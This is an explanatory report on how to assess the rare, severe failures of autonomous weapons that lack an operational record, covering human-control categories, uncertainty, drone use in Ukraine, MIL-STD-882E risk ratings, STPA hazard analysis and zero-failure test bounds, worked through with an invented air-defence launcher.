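# Assessing rare, severe failures of autonomous weapons that have no operational record

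## Why there is no failure record to count

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. Navies have had simple ones for decades, because a missile can reach a ship before the crew can decide how to respond. Armies now want them on drones, since jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The danger is a wrong engagement, which is an attack on a person or object the operators did not intend the weapon to attack, such as a friendly aircraft or a school bus. Someone has to judge how likely that is before a military fields the weapon, usually with no past cases to count.

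### Three kinds of human control

How far a failure spreads depends on what people can still do once the weapon is running. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a think tank study, sorts weapons on that basis.

In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task and then waits for a person to approve the next one. The American HARM missile is an example. It homes in on an enemy radar without help, but a person has picked that radar, and the flight lasts about four and a half minutes. If the missile hits the wrong thing, the crew can decide not to fire another.

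In supervised operation, the weapon selects and engages targets on its own while a person watches and can halt it. The Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, works this way in its automatic mode. The ability to halt the gun is less useful if it fires before a sailor can tell that something is wrong.

In fully autonomous operation, nobody can intervene in time. Scharre's example is the Harpy, a drone that searches a wide area for radars for more than two and a half hours and dives into one when it finds it. Its operators know roughly where radars are likely to be, but not which one it will hit.

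The US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers supervised weapons. Under this definition, the Phalanx and the Harpy are autonomous weapons, but the HARM is not.

### Probability without past events

Risk combines the probability of a failure with its consequences. People usually estimate the probability from past failures. An airline, for example, counts engine shutdowns and divides by hours flown. For wrong engagements by a new weapon, the count is zero, and it is often unclear what to divide by.

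One invented example is an air-defence launcher that guards an airfield. Once its crew switches it on, it picks out hostile aircraft and fires at them while the crew watches. Each friendly aircraft that appears as a track on its radar is one occasion on which it could fire at a friendly aircraft by mistake. Reliability engineers call such an occasion a demand, and the chance of failure on one demand is the failure probability per demand. Exposure is the number of demands the whole fleet meets in a stated period.

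Suppose the invented weapon has met 300 friendly tracks in trials and fired at none of them. If its true failure probability were one in 1,000, and each track were an independent trial, this result would occur about 74% of the time (0.999^300). If the probability were one in 100,000, it would occur 99.7% of the time. A trial with no failures is therefore likely with either weapon. But in a war where the fleet meets 10,000 friendly tracks a year, the first weapon would attack about ten friendly aircraft a year, and the second about one every ten years. Observing no failures in 300 tracks is far too little evidence to conclude that failures are rare.

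This example involves two kinds of uncertainty that are easily confused, which statisticians call aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation. Someone who knew for certain that the probability was one in 1,000 still could not predict which aircraft the weapon would attack, and the same weapon might attack six one year and fourteen the next. No amount of testing reduces this variation. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, in this case about whether the weapon's probability is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and evidence can reduce it. An assessor who reports only "one in 10,000" accounts for chance variation but omits the uncertainty about the probability itself.

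"Chance" is also hard to define for software failures, because a program given the same inputs will generally do the same thing. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. He takes the story from a retired general's remarks on CNN, so the details may be inexact. Testing had missed the fault, even though everyone knew the date line was there. The fault posed no danger to an aircraft that stayed on one side of the line but affected all eight that crossed it, so any element of chance was in where the aircraft flew.

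A failure probability therefore belongs to a weapon together with its operational profile, which is the mix of situations the weapon meets in use and how often it meets each one. Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives an invented example of a drone that recognises enemy armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Despite its high accuracy, the drone is alarming wherever it might encounter school buses. The article's remedy is to change the mix by flying at night and away from schools, which lowers the chance of killing children without changing the software. This dependence on the mix also means that a figure from one theatre may be worthless in the next.

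### Why the count stays at zero

These weapons have no failure record partly because they seldom fire. A live shot uses up a missile and a target, and no range officer will fly crewed friendly aircraft past an armed launcher to see whether it holds fire. A gun that defends a ship may go years without facing an attack. Situations that would cause a dangerous failure are rarer still, since testers may not have thought to set them up.

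Those who do have data tend not to share it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine had retrained publicly available AI models on its own extensive data from frontline combat. Such data would help any outside assessor, but it could also show the enemy what the models recognise and what they miss, so there is a good military reason to keep it secret.

The weapon's software also changes. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes US guidance, in force since September 2026, that aims to speed up software delivery and treats AI coding tools as a major help. It requires human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Quick repairs are mostly good for safety but bad for record-keeping. If the invented air-defence weapon has handled 5,000 demands without a failure on one version of its software, those demands are evidence about the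 next version only to the extent that somebody can show the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. That is hard to show for a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following written rules, because retraining it on new examples can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

The opponent changes too. The governing US directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Engines and bridges do not face an opponent who searches for their weak points, but weapons do. An enemy who discovers that a certain radio signal or paint pattern draws fire onto the wrong object will use it again, and a failure that used to happen by accident once in 10,000 demands will then happen whenever the enemy causes it. A long record without failures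 against last year's tactics is therefore little evidence that a weapon will work against new ones.

Some failures also go unnoticed. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes a failure, in which a system does not perform as intended, from an accident, in which the failure harms people. It also notes that a failing system may keep functioning in a very altered way. Operators at the launch site may be unable to tell whether a drone has dived on a tank or a tractor. If the invented air-defence weapon locks on to a friendly airliner and drops the lock a second later for some unrelated reason, it has come close to its worst possible failure but left no wreck to investigate. A unit that learns it has hit the wrong people may also choose not to record it.

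### Drones in Ukraine and the Middle East

In late 2026, there is still no record of autonomous weapon failures to count, even though drones dominate the war in Ukraine and many of them use AI.

Drones are certainly used on a large scale in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said they carried out over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a lower figure of roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. It also says Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month.

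But these figures cover all drones, and a typical strike with one small drone still involves three to six people, by CSIS's count. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one percent of the roughly two million drones it produced that year, according to an earlier CSIS report cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The share has very likely grown since. Trench Art, a site on military affairs, dates the large-scale use of AI terminal guidance to 2025 for small quadcopters and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. With terminal guidance, a pilot usually picks the target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming is worst. The earlier CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, says that such systems typically do not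 find, select and engage targets by themselves. They are semi-autonomous, closer to the HARM than to the Harpy, and their record is evidence of how well a drone stays on a target that a human chose.

A few cases come closer to full autonomy. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes a weapons expert who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, describes the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 as fully autonomous. Experts disagree on how many such weapons exist. CSIS's July paper states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, but a few pages later it states that Russia is already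 fielding fully autonomous systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, attributes part of the disagreement to the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

The evidence from the Middle East is thinner. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* reports that the Israeli programs Lavender and Where's Daddy proposed people and places to attack, and that officers often had only seconds to accept or reject a proposal. That may be too little time for real judgement, but a human still formally decided on each attack, so these programs provide no record for weapons that decide alone.

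Even where a weapon does choose its own targets, a failure rate requires three things that public reports from these wars do not supply.

One missing figure is the number of demands, meaning the occasions on which the weapon could have wrongly engaged something. The published figures count launches and hits. According to The Decoder, AI guidance raised the hit rate of small drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is a big military gain, but it is almost no help in estimating the rate of wrong engagements. For a Hornet, the relevant demands are the civilian lorries and friendly vehicles that passed under its camera and that it should have left alone, and a hit rate leaves all of those out. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of miss. A drone that crashed in a field and a drone that flew into a farmhouse are both recorded as "did not hit the target".

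A failure record also requires someone to check what the weapon hit. In June 2026 the head of a Ukrainian drone company disclosed a test from about two years earlier, which ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) reported as the maker's claim. Ten drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut, then searched for targets and attacked them without human involvement. According to OKO.press, the launching unit had no link to the drones and no footage of the attacks. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a truck, and the testers concluded that the ten drones were responsible. The company head was not present at the test, and the Ukrainian ministries did not answer questions. A Bulgarian report of the same test, *Украински AI*, puts the number of soldiers killed at two and notes that Ukraine's rules currently forbid fully autonomous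 targeting in the final stage of an attack, which gives units little reason to publish results. This procedure would not reliably have revealed whether the drones also hit something they should not have.

The Zaporizhzhia strike, which killed three civilians, is harder still to classify. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that investigators found an onboard minicomputer and no communication antennas in the wreckage, and judged that the drone had most likely aimed at propane tanks by a petrol station. If its Russian operators sent it to burn fuel tanks, it did what they intended, however unlawful that may have been, but if they sent it after military trucks, it failed. The wreckage doesn't show which target they intended, so the strike can't be classified as either a wrong engagement or an intended one.

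A weapon also has to stay the same for long enough to collect a failure record. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described reported glitches in the lock-on mode of Russia's Lancet-3 drone in late 2023 and early 2024, including footage of one that locked on to an armoured vehicle and swerved away at the last moment. This failure counts against the current Lancet only if the maker has not since repaired the fault. The same problem arises for each of 400 types of drone, and pooling their records would not give the failure rate of any particular weapon.

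If the number of demands and the share of failures that come to light are unknown, one known failure is consistent with very different failure probabilities. The number of publicly known failures is roughly the number of demands, times the failure probability per demand, times the share of failures that come to light. Suppose, with invented figures, that one wrong engagement by a drone has become known. With 100,000 demands and half of all failures coming to light, the failure probability is about one in 50,000. With 10,000 demands and one failure in twenty coming to light, it is about one in 500, a hundred times higher.

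The war is still useful to an assessor, mostly for identifying possible failures. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian specialist warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could suffer a system error and threaten friendly troops or civilians. Testers can look for this failure, but he does not say how often it occurs. A defence ministry with its own flight logs could estimate the frequency better than outsiders can, provided it kept the logs by software version and sent people to inspect the impact sites.

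### The order of the assessor's work

Without a record, the estimate has to come from other material, and each step uses the result of the one before. The assessor first defines which attacks count as failures, what counts as one demand, how large the exposure will be and what failure rate would be tolerable. The assessor then tests the weapon. Even a test series with no failures gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability. If the true probability were above that bound, the observed result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Far too few live tests can be run to make the bound low enough, so the assessor uses simulation to search for rare situations in which the weapon fails. Older weapons, tested components and expert opinion can supply a prior, which is a probability distribution representing what the assessor believed before seeing the test evidence.

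The resulting estimate will be unreliable, so the next task is to limit damage potential, Scharre's term for the harm a failing weapon can do before someone stops it or it stops itself. Common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several weapons or safeguards fail together, need special attention. For example, eight F-22s had computer failures at the same time when they crossed the International Date Line. The developer then sets out a safety argument, also called an assurance case, which links the safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. The assessor must estimate argument doubt, the probability that the argument itself rests on a false assumption or a faulty step. Someone then decides whether to field the weapon and on what conditions. One condition should be that its users start keeping an operational record.

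## Defining the failure, the exposure and the tolerable rate

An assessor can only check a claim that names the event, the demand, the exposure and the highest probability the owner will tolerate. The claim that an air-defence launcher "might" shoot down a friendly aircraft is too vague to check, because almost any trial result is compatible with it. For the hypothetical launcher that guards an airfield, the claim is that it will not engage friendly or civilian aircraft in automatic mode. The fleet will encounter 50,000 tracks of these aircraft in a year, and its owner tolerates a 1% chance of a wrong engagement in that year.

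### From a worry to a number

The failure being assessed is a launch at a friendly or civilian aircraft. The definition covers launches rather than only hits because a missile that misses an airliner misses by luck, and the fault behind the launch is the same. It includes launches that result from a crew's mistake or an out-of-date airspace plan. If it covered only software malfunctions, the developer could meet the target by attributing launches to other causes. A lock-on to such an aircraft that ends without a launch doesn't count, but the crew should still log it, since these near misses will probably accumulate faster than any other record.

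In this case, the demand is one friendly or civilian track, and one aircraft's passage through the zone counts as one track however often the radar loses it. Without this rule, a radar that loses an aircraft behind a hill and finds it again would add a second demand. Counting each decision as a demand would distort the rate much more. Software that reclassifies each track every second makes 600 decisions about one aircraft in ten minutes, so the failure probability per decision would be about 600 times lower than the probability per track for the same weapon.

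The exposure of 50,000 tracks a year covers the whole fleet and includes civilian traffic, which is why it is higher than the 10,000 friendly tracks in the earlier example. If p is the failure probability per track and the tracks are independent, the chance of a year without a wrong engagement is (1 − p)^50,000. For that chance to be 99%, p must be about one in 5 million. Dividing 1% by 50,000 gives nearly the same answer.

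The owner chooses the tolerable rate, here a 1% chance of a wrong engagement per year. This is less strict than it sounds. It averages one wrong engagement per century, but over 20 years of service the chance of at least one is 18%. A military that fielded ten types of weapon with the same tolerance would accept a nearly 10% chance of at least one wrong engagement every year.

Failures may also cluster. Four fighters that return in formation with the same wrong identification code could all look hostile. If wrong engagements happened only in groups of four, then at 2 in 10 million per track the fleet would still attack an average of 0.01 aircraft a year, but the chance of any wrong engagement in a given year would fall to 0.25%, or one incident every 400 years on average. The weapon would do better than its target even though the average harm was the same and each incident involved four aircraft.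 The owner therefore needs a separate limit on how many aircraft one failure can destroy.

An average over all tracks can also hide which tracks are dangerous. Suppose 49,000 of the 50,000 tracks are routine flights with working transponders, the radio devices that identify an aircraft, and the weapon never fires at those. The other 1,000 are damaged, off course or silent. To meet the target, the weapon must fail on no more than one in 100,000 of these difficult tracks. If jamming doubles the number of difficult tracks, the yearly risk doubles, although total traffic hardly changes. A claim is therefore incomplete without an operational profile.

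### Rating the risk under MIL-STD-882E

American programmes express such risks in the terms of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which applies to every kind of military equipment. The Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to follow this standard. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes its latest amendment, Change 1, issued in September 2023. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and included measures against such harm among the requirements that a programme may have to identify. Hales lists no change to the rules for software. A working group has since found 62 gaps in the standard, according to slides from NDIA, the US defence industry association, and has discussed a successor, 882F. Guidance from the Department of the Air Force (2026), dated 1 May, still cites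 882E with Change 1.

Under the standard, an assessor rates each hazard by severity and probability. The top severity category, Catastrophic, begins at a single death or a loss of $10 million. The invented launcher's wrong engagement clearly belongs in this category, but a wrong engagement that destroyed an airliner with 200 people on board would get the same severity rating.

The probability levels are Frequent, Probable, Occasional, Remote and Improbable, plus Eliminated for hazards that no longer exist. An optional appendix gives example lower bounds of one in 10 for Frequent, one in 100 for Probable, one in 1,000 for Occasional and one in a million for Remote. Anything rarer is Improbable. A matrix combines the severity and probability ratings. For a Catastrophic hazard, the top three probability levels give High risk, Remote gives Serious and Improbable gives Medium.

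These figures mean little without a denominator, and the appendix allows several, including missile firings, flight hours and years of service. The table applies the example figures to the invented weapon, assuming that it fails at exactly its tolerable rate and that the fleet has 50 launchers.

| Denominator | Chance of a wrong engagement | Probability level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One track | 2 in 10 million | Improbable | Medium |
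| One launcher for one year | 2 in 10,000 | Remote | Serious |
| The whole fleet for one year | 1 in 100 | Probable | High |

All three rows describe the same weapon with the same risk. A developer who wants quick approval will prefer the top row. The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions, so an assessor given a "Medium" rating can and should ask what the denominator was.

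Where no frequency data exist, the standard allows programmes to rely on verbal descriptions of the levels. For a weapon with 300 trial tracks, a panel that chooses "Improbable" over "Remote" is mostly guessing, and the programme then uses that guess in the matrix to assign an official risk level.

### Software control and rigour

The Department of Defense treats software differently. Its standard states that finding the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical ...". This is right for new weapons, which have no operational record, but too sweeping as a general rule. Tens of millions of recorded demands on one unchanged version, in an unchanged operational profile, would be good evidence of that probability.

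Programmes instead classify software by how much it controls. The highest of five categories is for software that commands dangerous hardware when no person or other system can safely intervene. The second is for software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, the third for software that issues commands someone else must complete, the fourth for software that only informs a decision, and the fifth for software with no effect on safety. The standard calls the second category "semi-autonomous", which is confusing because Scharre uses that term for a weapon that waits for human approval.

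The hypothetical launcher belongs in the highest category if its crew can't react before a launch, and in the one below if they can. For a Catastrophic hazard, both categories require the strictest level of rigour. The developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If a crew member had to complete each launch command and the system had redundant safeguards, code analysis would no longer be compulsory.

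The advantages of this approach are that it directs the most work to the most dangerous functions early on, doesn't require anyone to make up a number, and makes skipped work visible. If a programme skips the strictest tasks, it must record the software's contribution as High risk, and its manager must decide whether to pay for the work or ask someone to formally accept that risk.

But the result is a list of completed tasks. Nobody can convert "code analysed" into a chance of failure per track, so the list can't show whether the launcher meets its target of one in 5 million. As a rough substitute, an appendix rates risk by counting the remaining safeguards. A software defect that can lead directly to a catastrophic accident is High risk. With one independent interlock or human action left, the risk is Serious, with two it is Medium, and with three it can be Low. The launcher crew's hold-fire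 button might count as one of these safeguards, but it isn't independent if the crew decides when to press it using a display fed by the faulty computer.

The rules also fit learned software poorly. Reviewing a neural network's code checks its arithmetic but not what it has learned from its examples. NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, pointed out in slides on AI and these rules that such software needs the right training as well as the right algorithm, and that expectations for it must include a likelihood of success. This reintroduces the probability that the software rules had avoided. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) also criticizes the military standard for giving little detail on which mitigations suit which level of risk, and draws on a car industry standard to address this.

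### Finding the ways it could happen

Testers cannot use a tolerable rate until someone works out how a wrong engagement could happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for doing this, and its standard manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). STPA is based on the observation that accidents can result from interactions between components even when none of them has failed.

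Thomas (2024), in an introduction to the method, gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed while landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which set off the touchdown signal, so the computer registered a landing and shut off the thrusters. The sensor had responded to a real movement, and the software had worked as programmed.

The analysis starts with the losses that the owner wants to prevent. For the invented launcher, these are deaths aboard friendly or civilian aircraft and the destruction of the airfield. The list must include the airfield because a launcher that never fired would otherwise cause none of the listed losses. The analysts then name the hazards, which VTT, a Finnish research centre, defines as system states that come before a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. The launcher's main hazard is a missile in flight towards a friendly or civilian aircraft.

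Next the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and which information comes back. An operations centre sends the crew an airspace plan. The crew loads the plan, switches automatic mode on or off and can order the launcher to hold fire. A fire-control computer commands the launcher. Radar tracks and transponder replies go back to the computer, which feeds the crew's display. In Thomas's terms, each controller has a process model (its current picture of what it controls) and a control algorithm (the rules it uses to choose an action).

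The analysts then look for circumstances in which each command in the structure would be unsafe, considering four ways a command can go wrong.

| What goes wrong with the command | Example for the invented launcher |
|---|---|
| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | The computer orders a launch at a friendly transport aircraft |
| The controller does not give it when needed | The computer orders no launch and a hostile drone reaches the airfield |
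| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew orders the launcher to hold fire after the missile has left |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer keeps guiding a missile after the crew has identified the target as friendly |

The last step is to find causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. One such command could be the launch at a friendly transport aircraft returning to the airfield.

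The computer may misidentify the transport because information is missing, for example if the transponder was damaged over the front and doesn't reply. The information may also arrive but be attached to the wrong aircraft. If a hostile drone crosses the transport's path, the radar can swap the two tracks, and the transport gets the label "hostile". Or the information may be out of date. If the operations centre moved the return route at noon but the crew loaded the morning's plan, the transport appears where no friendly aircraft should be.

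The computer may also have a correct picture but apply a bad rule. For example, it might treat a steep descent towards the airfield as an attack, although pilots under threat from shoulder-fired missiles descend steeply on purpose. Similarly, the crew could press the hold-fire button in time if their display showed that the track was uncertain, but it shows only a red symbol.

All of these scenarios except the damaged transponder can happen with every component in working order. Each also suggests a design requirement and a test. For instance, the computer should identify both aircraft again after their tracks cross, and testers can check this by flying two drones across each other's paths. The launcher could refuse to enter automatic mode with an old airspace plan. STPA is most useful to an assessor for indicating which situations the tests and simulations should include, though it does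 not give probabilities.

The method is little help in analysing how a learned classifier goes wrong internally. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) provides useful questions for this. Analysts ask how often the output is acceptable, whether its errors have a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same answer. They also ask whether a small change in the input can flip the answer, how the system reports its own confidence, and how performance declines near the edge of the conditions it was built for. In the launcher's case, a small change could make a track's label flicker between "friendly" and "hostile" as the aircraft banks, and one moment of "hostile" is enough for the launcher to fire.

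### Comparisons with older methods

Older methods start from different points. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts take each component in turn and work out what would happen if it broke. In a fault tree, they start with the accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Analysts examining the launcher component by component would quickly find the dead transponder but could easily miss the old airspace plan, because it involves no broken component. They could include the plan in a fault tree if they thought of it.

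Leveson, who created STPA, compares hazard analysis methods in a diagram from her slides for INCOSE, the systems engineering association. She assigns failures that aren't dangerous to failure mode analysis, dangers that involve no failure to STPA, and dangerous failures to several methods, including fault trees and STPA. The diagram helps explain the difference, but it is an argument by the method's inventor and doesn't measure how much each method misses in practice.

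Tree-based work on air defence has covered more than component failures. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) drew hazard trees for AI decision aids in air and missile defence. One traces an attack on non-hostile aircraft or ships back to poor training data. Their scenarios also include crews who distrust the computer and an AI that chooses wrongly when another AI disagrees with it, so a good analyst can evidently include interactions in a tree.

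The case for STPA is stronger when different organisations have built parts of a weapon separately. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes a related analysis designed for the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which combines elements that different programmes developed independently. Each programme can show that its own element works while nobody is responsible for how the elements interact. The invented launcher has the same problem if its radar, computer and airspace plan come from different suppliers.

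A fair comparison of methods would give separate teams the same weapon and the same number of working hours, then check the scenarios they list against later accidents. Without such a comparison, an assessor has no strong reason to insist on a single method. It is sensible to use STPA to find scenarios and a fault tree to combine their probabilities, and engineers who assess digital controls in nuclear plants have tried this combination.

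### Whether the list can be complete

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for completeness. Such a check can work within a given model. For example, if the launcher's control structure has six commands and each can go wrong in four ways, a reviewer can confirm that the analysts considered all 24 combinations.

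The reviewer can't confirm that the control structure is complete. A neighbouring battery might share its tracks over a data link missing from the diagram. A listed scenario can also be too general to help. An STPA of the F-22 would very likely have included "the computer receives position data it cannot handle", which covers the date line failure but would not have led anyone to test a flight across it.

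A method biologists use to count fish can estimate how many scenarios a list is missing. Two teams analyse the launcher separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first team finds 40 scenarios, the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing.

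This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that the teams miss different things, but engineers with the same training and the same drawings tend to overlook the same problems. It also leaves out scenarios that neither team could have imagined. The method is therefore better at showing that a list is incomplete than at confirming that nothing is missing. If the two teams agree on only a few scenarios, many more are almost certainly missing.

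The tolerable probability has to cover everything that could cause a wrong engagement, including scenarios the developer has not identified. If the developer divides all of the 2 in 10 million among the 46 known scenarios, it is assuming that the unknown ones have zero probability of causing a wrong engagement. The developer should reserve a share for them, even though the size of that share is a matter of judgement.

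### Normal accidents and their critics

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, thought that for some technologies no list of hazards could be good enough. His normal accident theory concerns systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning one problem quickly leads to the next. Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for discussion, but complex systems need decisions by the people on the spot who understand what is happening. An organisation can't fully meet both needs, so it will sometimes have accidents. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) agrees that traditional hazard analysis doesn't adequately capture such accidents, and her system-theoretic methods are an attempt to capture them better.

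*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a false alarm in 1979, when US warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. Data from a training tape had entered the system at the same time as a momentary circuit failure at a ground station. The United States began preparing to retaliate before the mistake was discovered.

Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons. The parts of a complex weapon can interact with each other and with their surroundings in too many ways for anyone to verify them all. Better design and testing can make failures rarer, but he considers them inevitable over a long enough period.

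Any failure probability above zero makes a failure inevitable eventually, so knowing that one will happen doesn't settle much. At 2 in 10 million per track, the invented fleet would make a wrong engagement about once a century, which its owner has already agreed to tolerate. The owner needs to know whether the true rate is one per century or one per month, and Perrow's theory does not supply rates. It does give a good reason to distrust very low estimates for the kind of weapon it describes. The launcher in automatic mode fits that description well, since only seconds pass between a wrong label and a launch.

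Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some groups run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. Their best-known examples include the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. According to this research, such organisations defer to expertise, study their failures closely, and move authority between commanders and front-line staff as the situation requires. Ding reports that some scholars have proposed these organisations as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

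The carriers are evidence that some complex organisations can avoid severe failures. But their crews operate the same equipment constantly and learn from small failures before large ones happen. The crew of a new launcher has few failures to study, and in automatic mode the launcher may fire before the crew can use its expertise to intervene. An organisation could still copy some of the conditions behind the Navy's record, mainly by running frequent exercises and logging near misses.

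Ding objects that both schools start too late, after a military has fielded the weapon. He cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, which sets requirements first, then moves through design, development, testing and deployment in order. Operators give feedback near the end, when changes are expensive. He argues that this leads to confusing controls, hidden weaknesses, and known faults that nobody fixes.

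He supports this with four cases. Three are accidents: the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003, and the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the *McCain*'s crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The fourth is a success from the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where a team that repeatedly updated its software in response to users reduced the risks.

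The most useful example in his article for an assessor is the Patriot battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software kept time less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a repair, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The crews' habits were missing from the operational profile. Asking future operators of the invented launcher how long they would leave it switched on might reveal a similar problem before the first test.

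Four cases can't show how much the development process contributes to accidents in general. If most US military software came from waterfall programmes, most accidents would involve such software even if the process were harmless. Evacuation software is also a weak comparison for a missile battery. The mechanism Ding describes is still plausible, and the Dhahran case fits it closely.

His remedy, frequent updates in response to operators, makes it harder to estimate a failure probability because each new version weakens the evidence from the last. A developer can reduce this problem by involving operators from the start, making most changes before the main test series, and making no changes during that series to the software that decides whether to fire.

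## What tests without a failure can show

Testers can remove the missiles from the hypothetical launcher, safely fly friendly aircraft past it, and log every launch command its computer issues. Suppose they do this for 1,500 friendly and civilian tracks with the software unchanged, and the computer issues no launch commands. That is a good result, but the owner still needs to know how high the failure probability could be.

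### The zero-failure bound

If the launcher's failure probability per track is p, it handles n independent tracks in a row without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would give such a clean series only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

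| Failure probability to rule out | Clean independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 5 million (the launcher's target) | about 15 million |

Live missiles are expensive, so missile programmes tend to stay near the top of this table. A programme that fires sixty missiles without a failure can only conclude that the failure rate is below about 4.9%.

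For the launcher, 1,500 clean tracks give an upper bound of about 0.002 wrong engagements per track. At that rate, a fleet that meets 50,000 tracks a year would make 100 wrong engagements a year. The true number may be far lower, but the test doesn't exclude 100. The owner tolerates an average of one per century, so the evidence falls short by a factor of 10,000. Closing that gap would take 15 million clean tracks, which is all the friendly and civilian traffic the fleet would meet in 300 years. Accepting less confidence helps little, since even a 50% bound would take about 3.5 million tracks.

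To be likely to pass such a test, a weapon must also have a true failure probability far below the target. A launcher with a true failure probability of exactly 2 in 10 million tracks would have only a 5% chance of completing 15 million without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure probability would need to be about 28 times lower than the target. Engineers call the chance of rejecting a good weapon the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The 95% bound controls only the consumer's risk.

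Testers can allow for some failures if they run more trials. According to *M85*, a study of a cluster munition (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), testers need 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100. The study suggests that a test that has had failures can continue until it reaches the larger number. This is too lenient. A weapon that fails one time in 100 has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, but about a 7.6% chance if testers may extend the series to 473 after a single failure. Further extensions raise the chance more. Testers should fix the number of trials and of permitted failures before they start.

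King and colleagues also describe 95% confidence as a less than 5% probability that the claim is false, which is a common misreading. The 5% is the chance that a weapon exactly at the bound would get through the test without a failure. The probability that the tested weapon is worse than the bound also depends on the prior, which is how likely a bad weapon was before testing.

### Life-critical software and driverless cars

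In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the same problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. The launcher's target, a 1% yearly risk for the fleet, is about 2 in 100 million per launcher-hour if 50 launchers stay switched on all year. Both failure rates are in the range Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability", which is anything below 1 in 10 million per hour.

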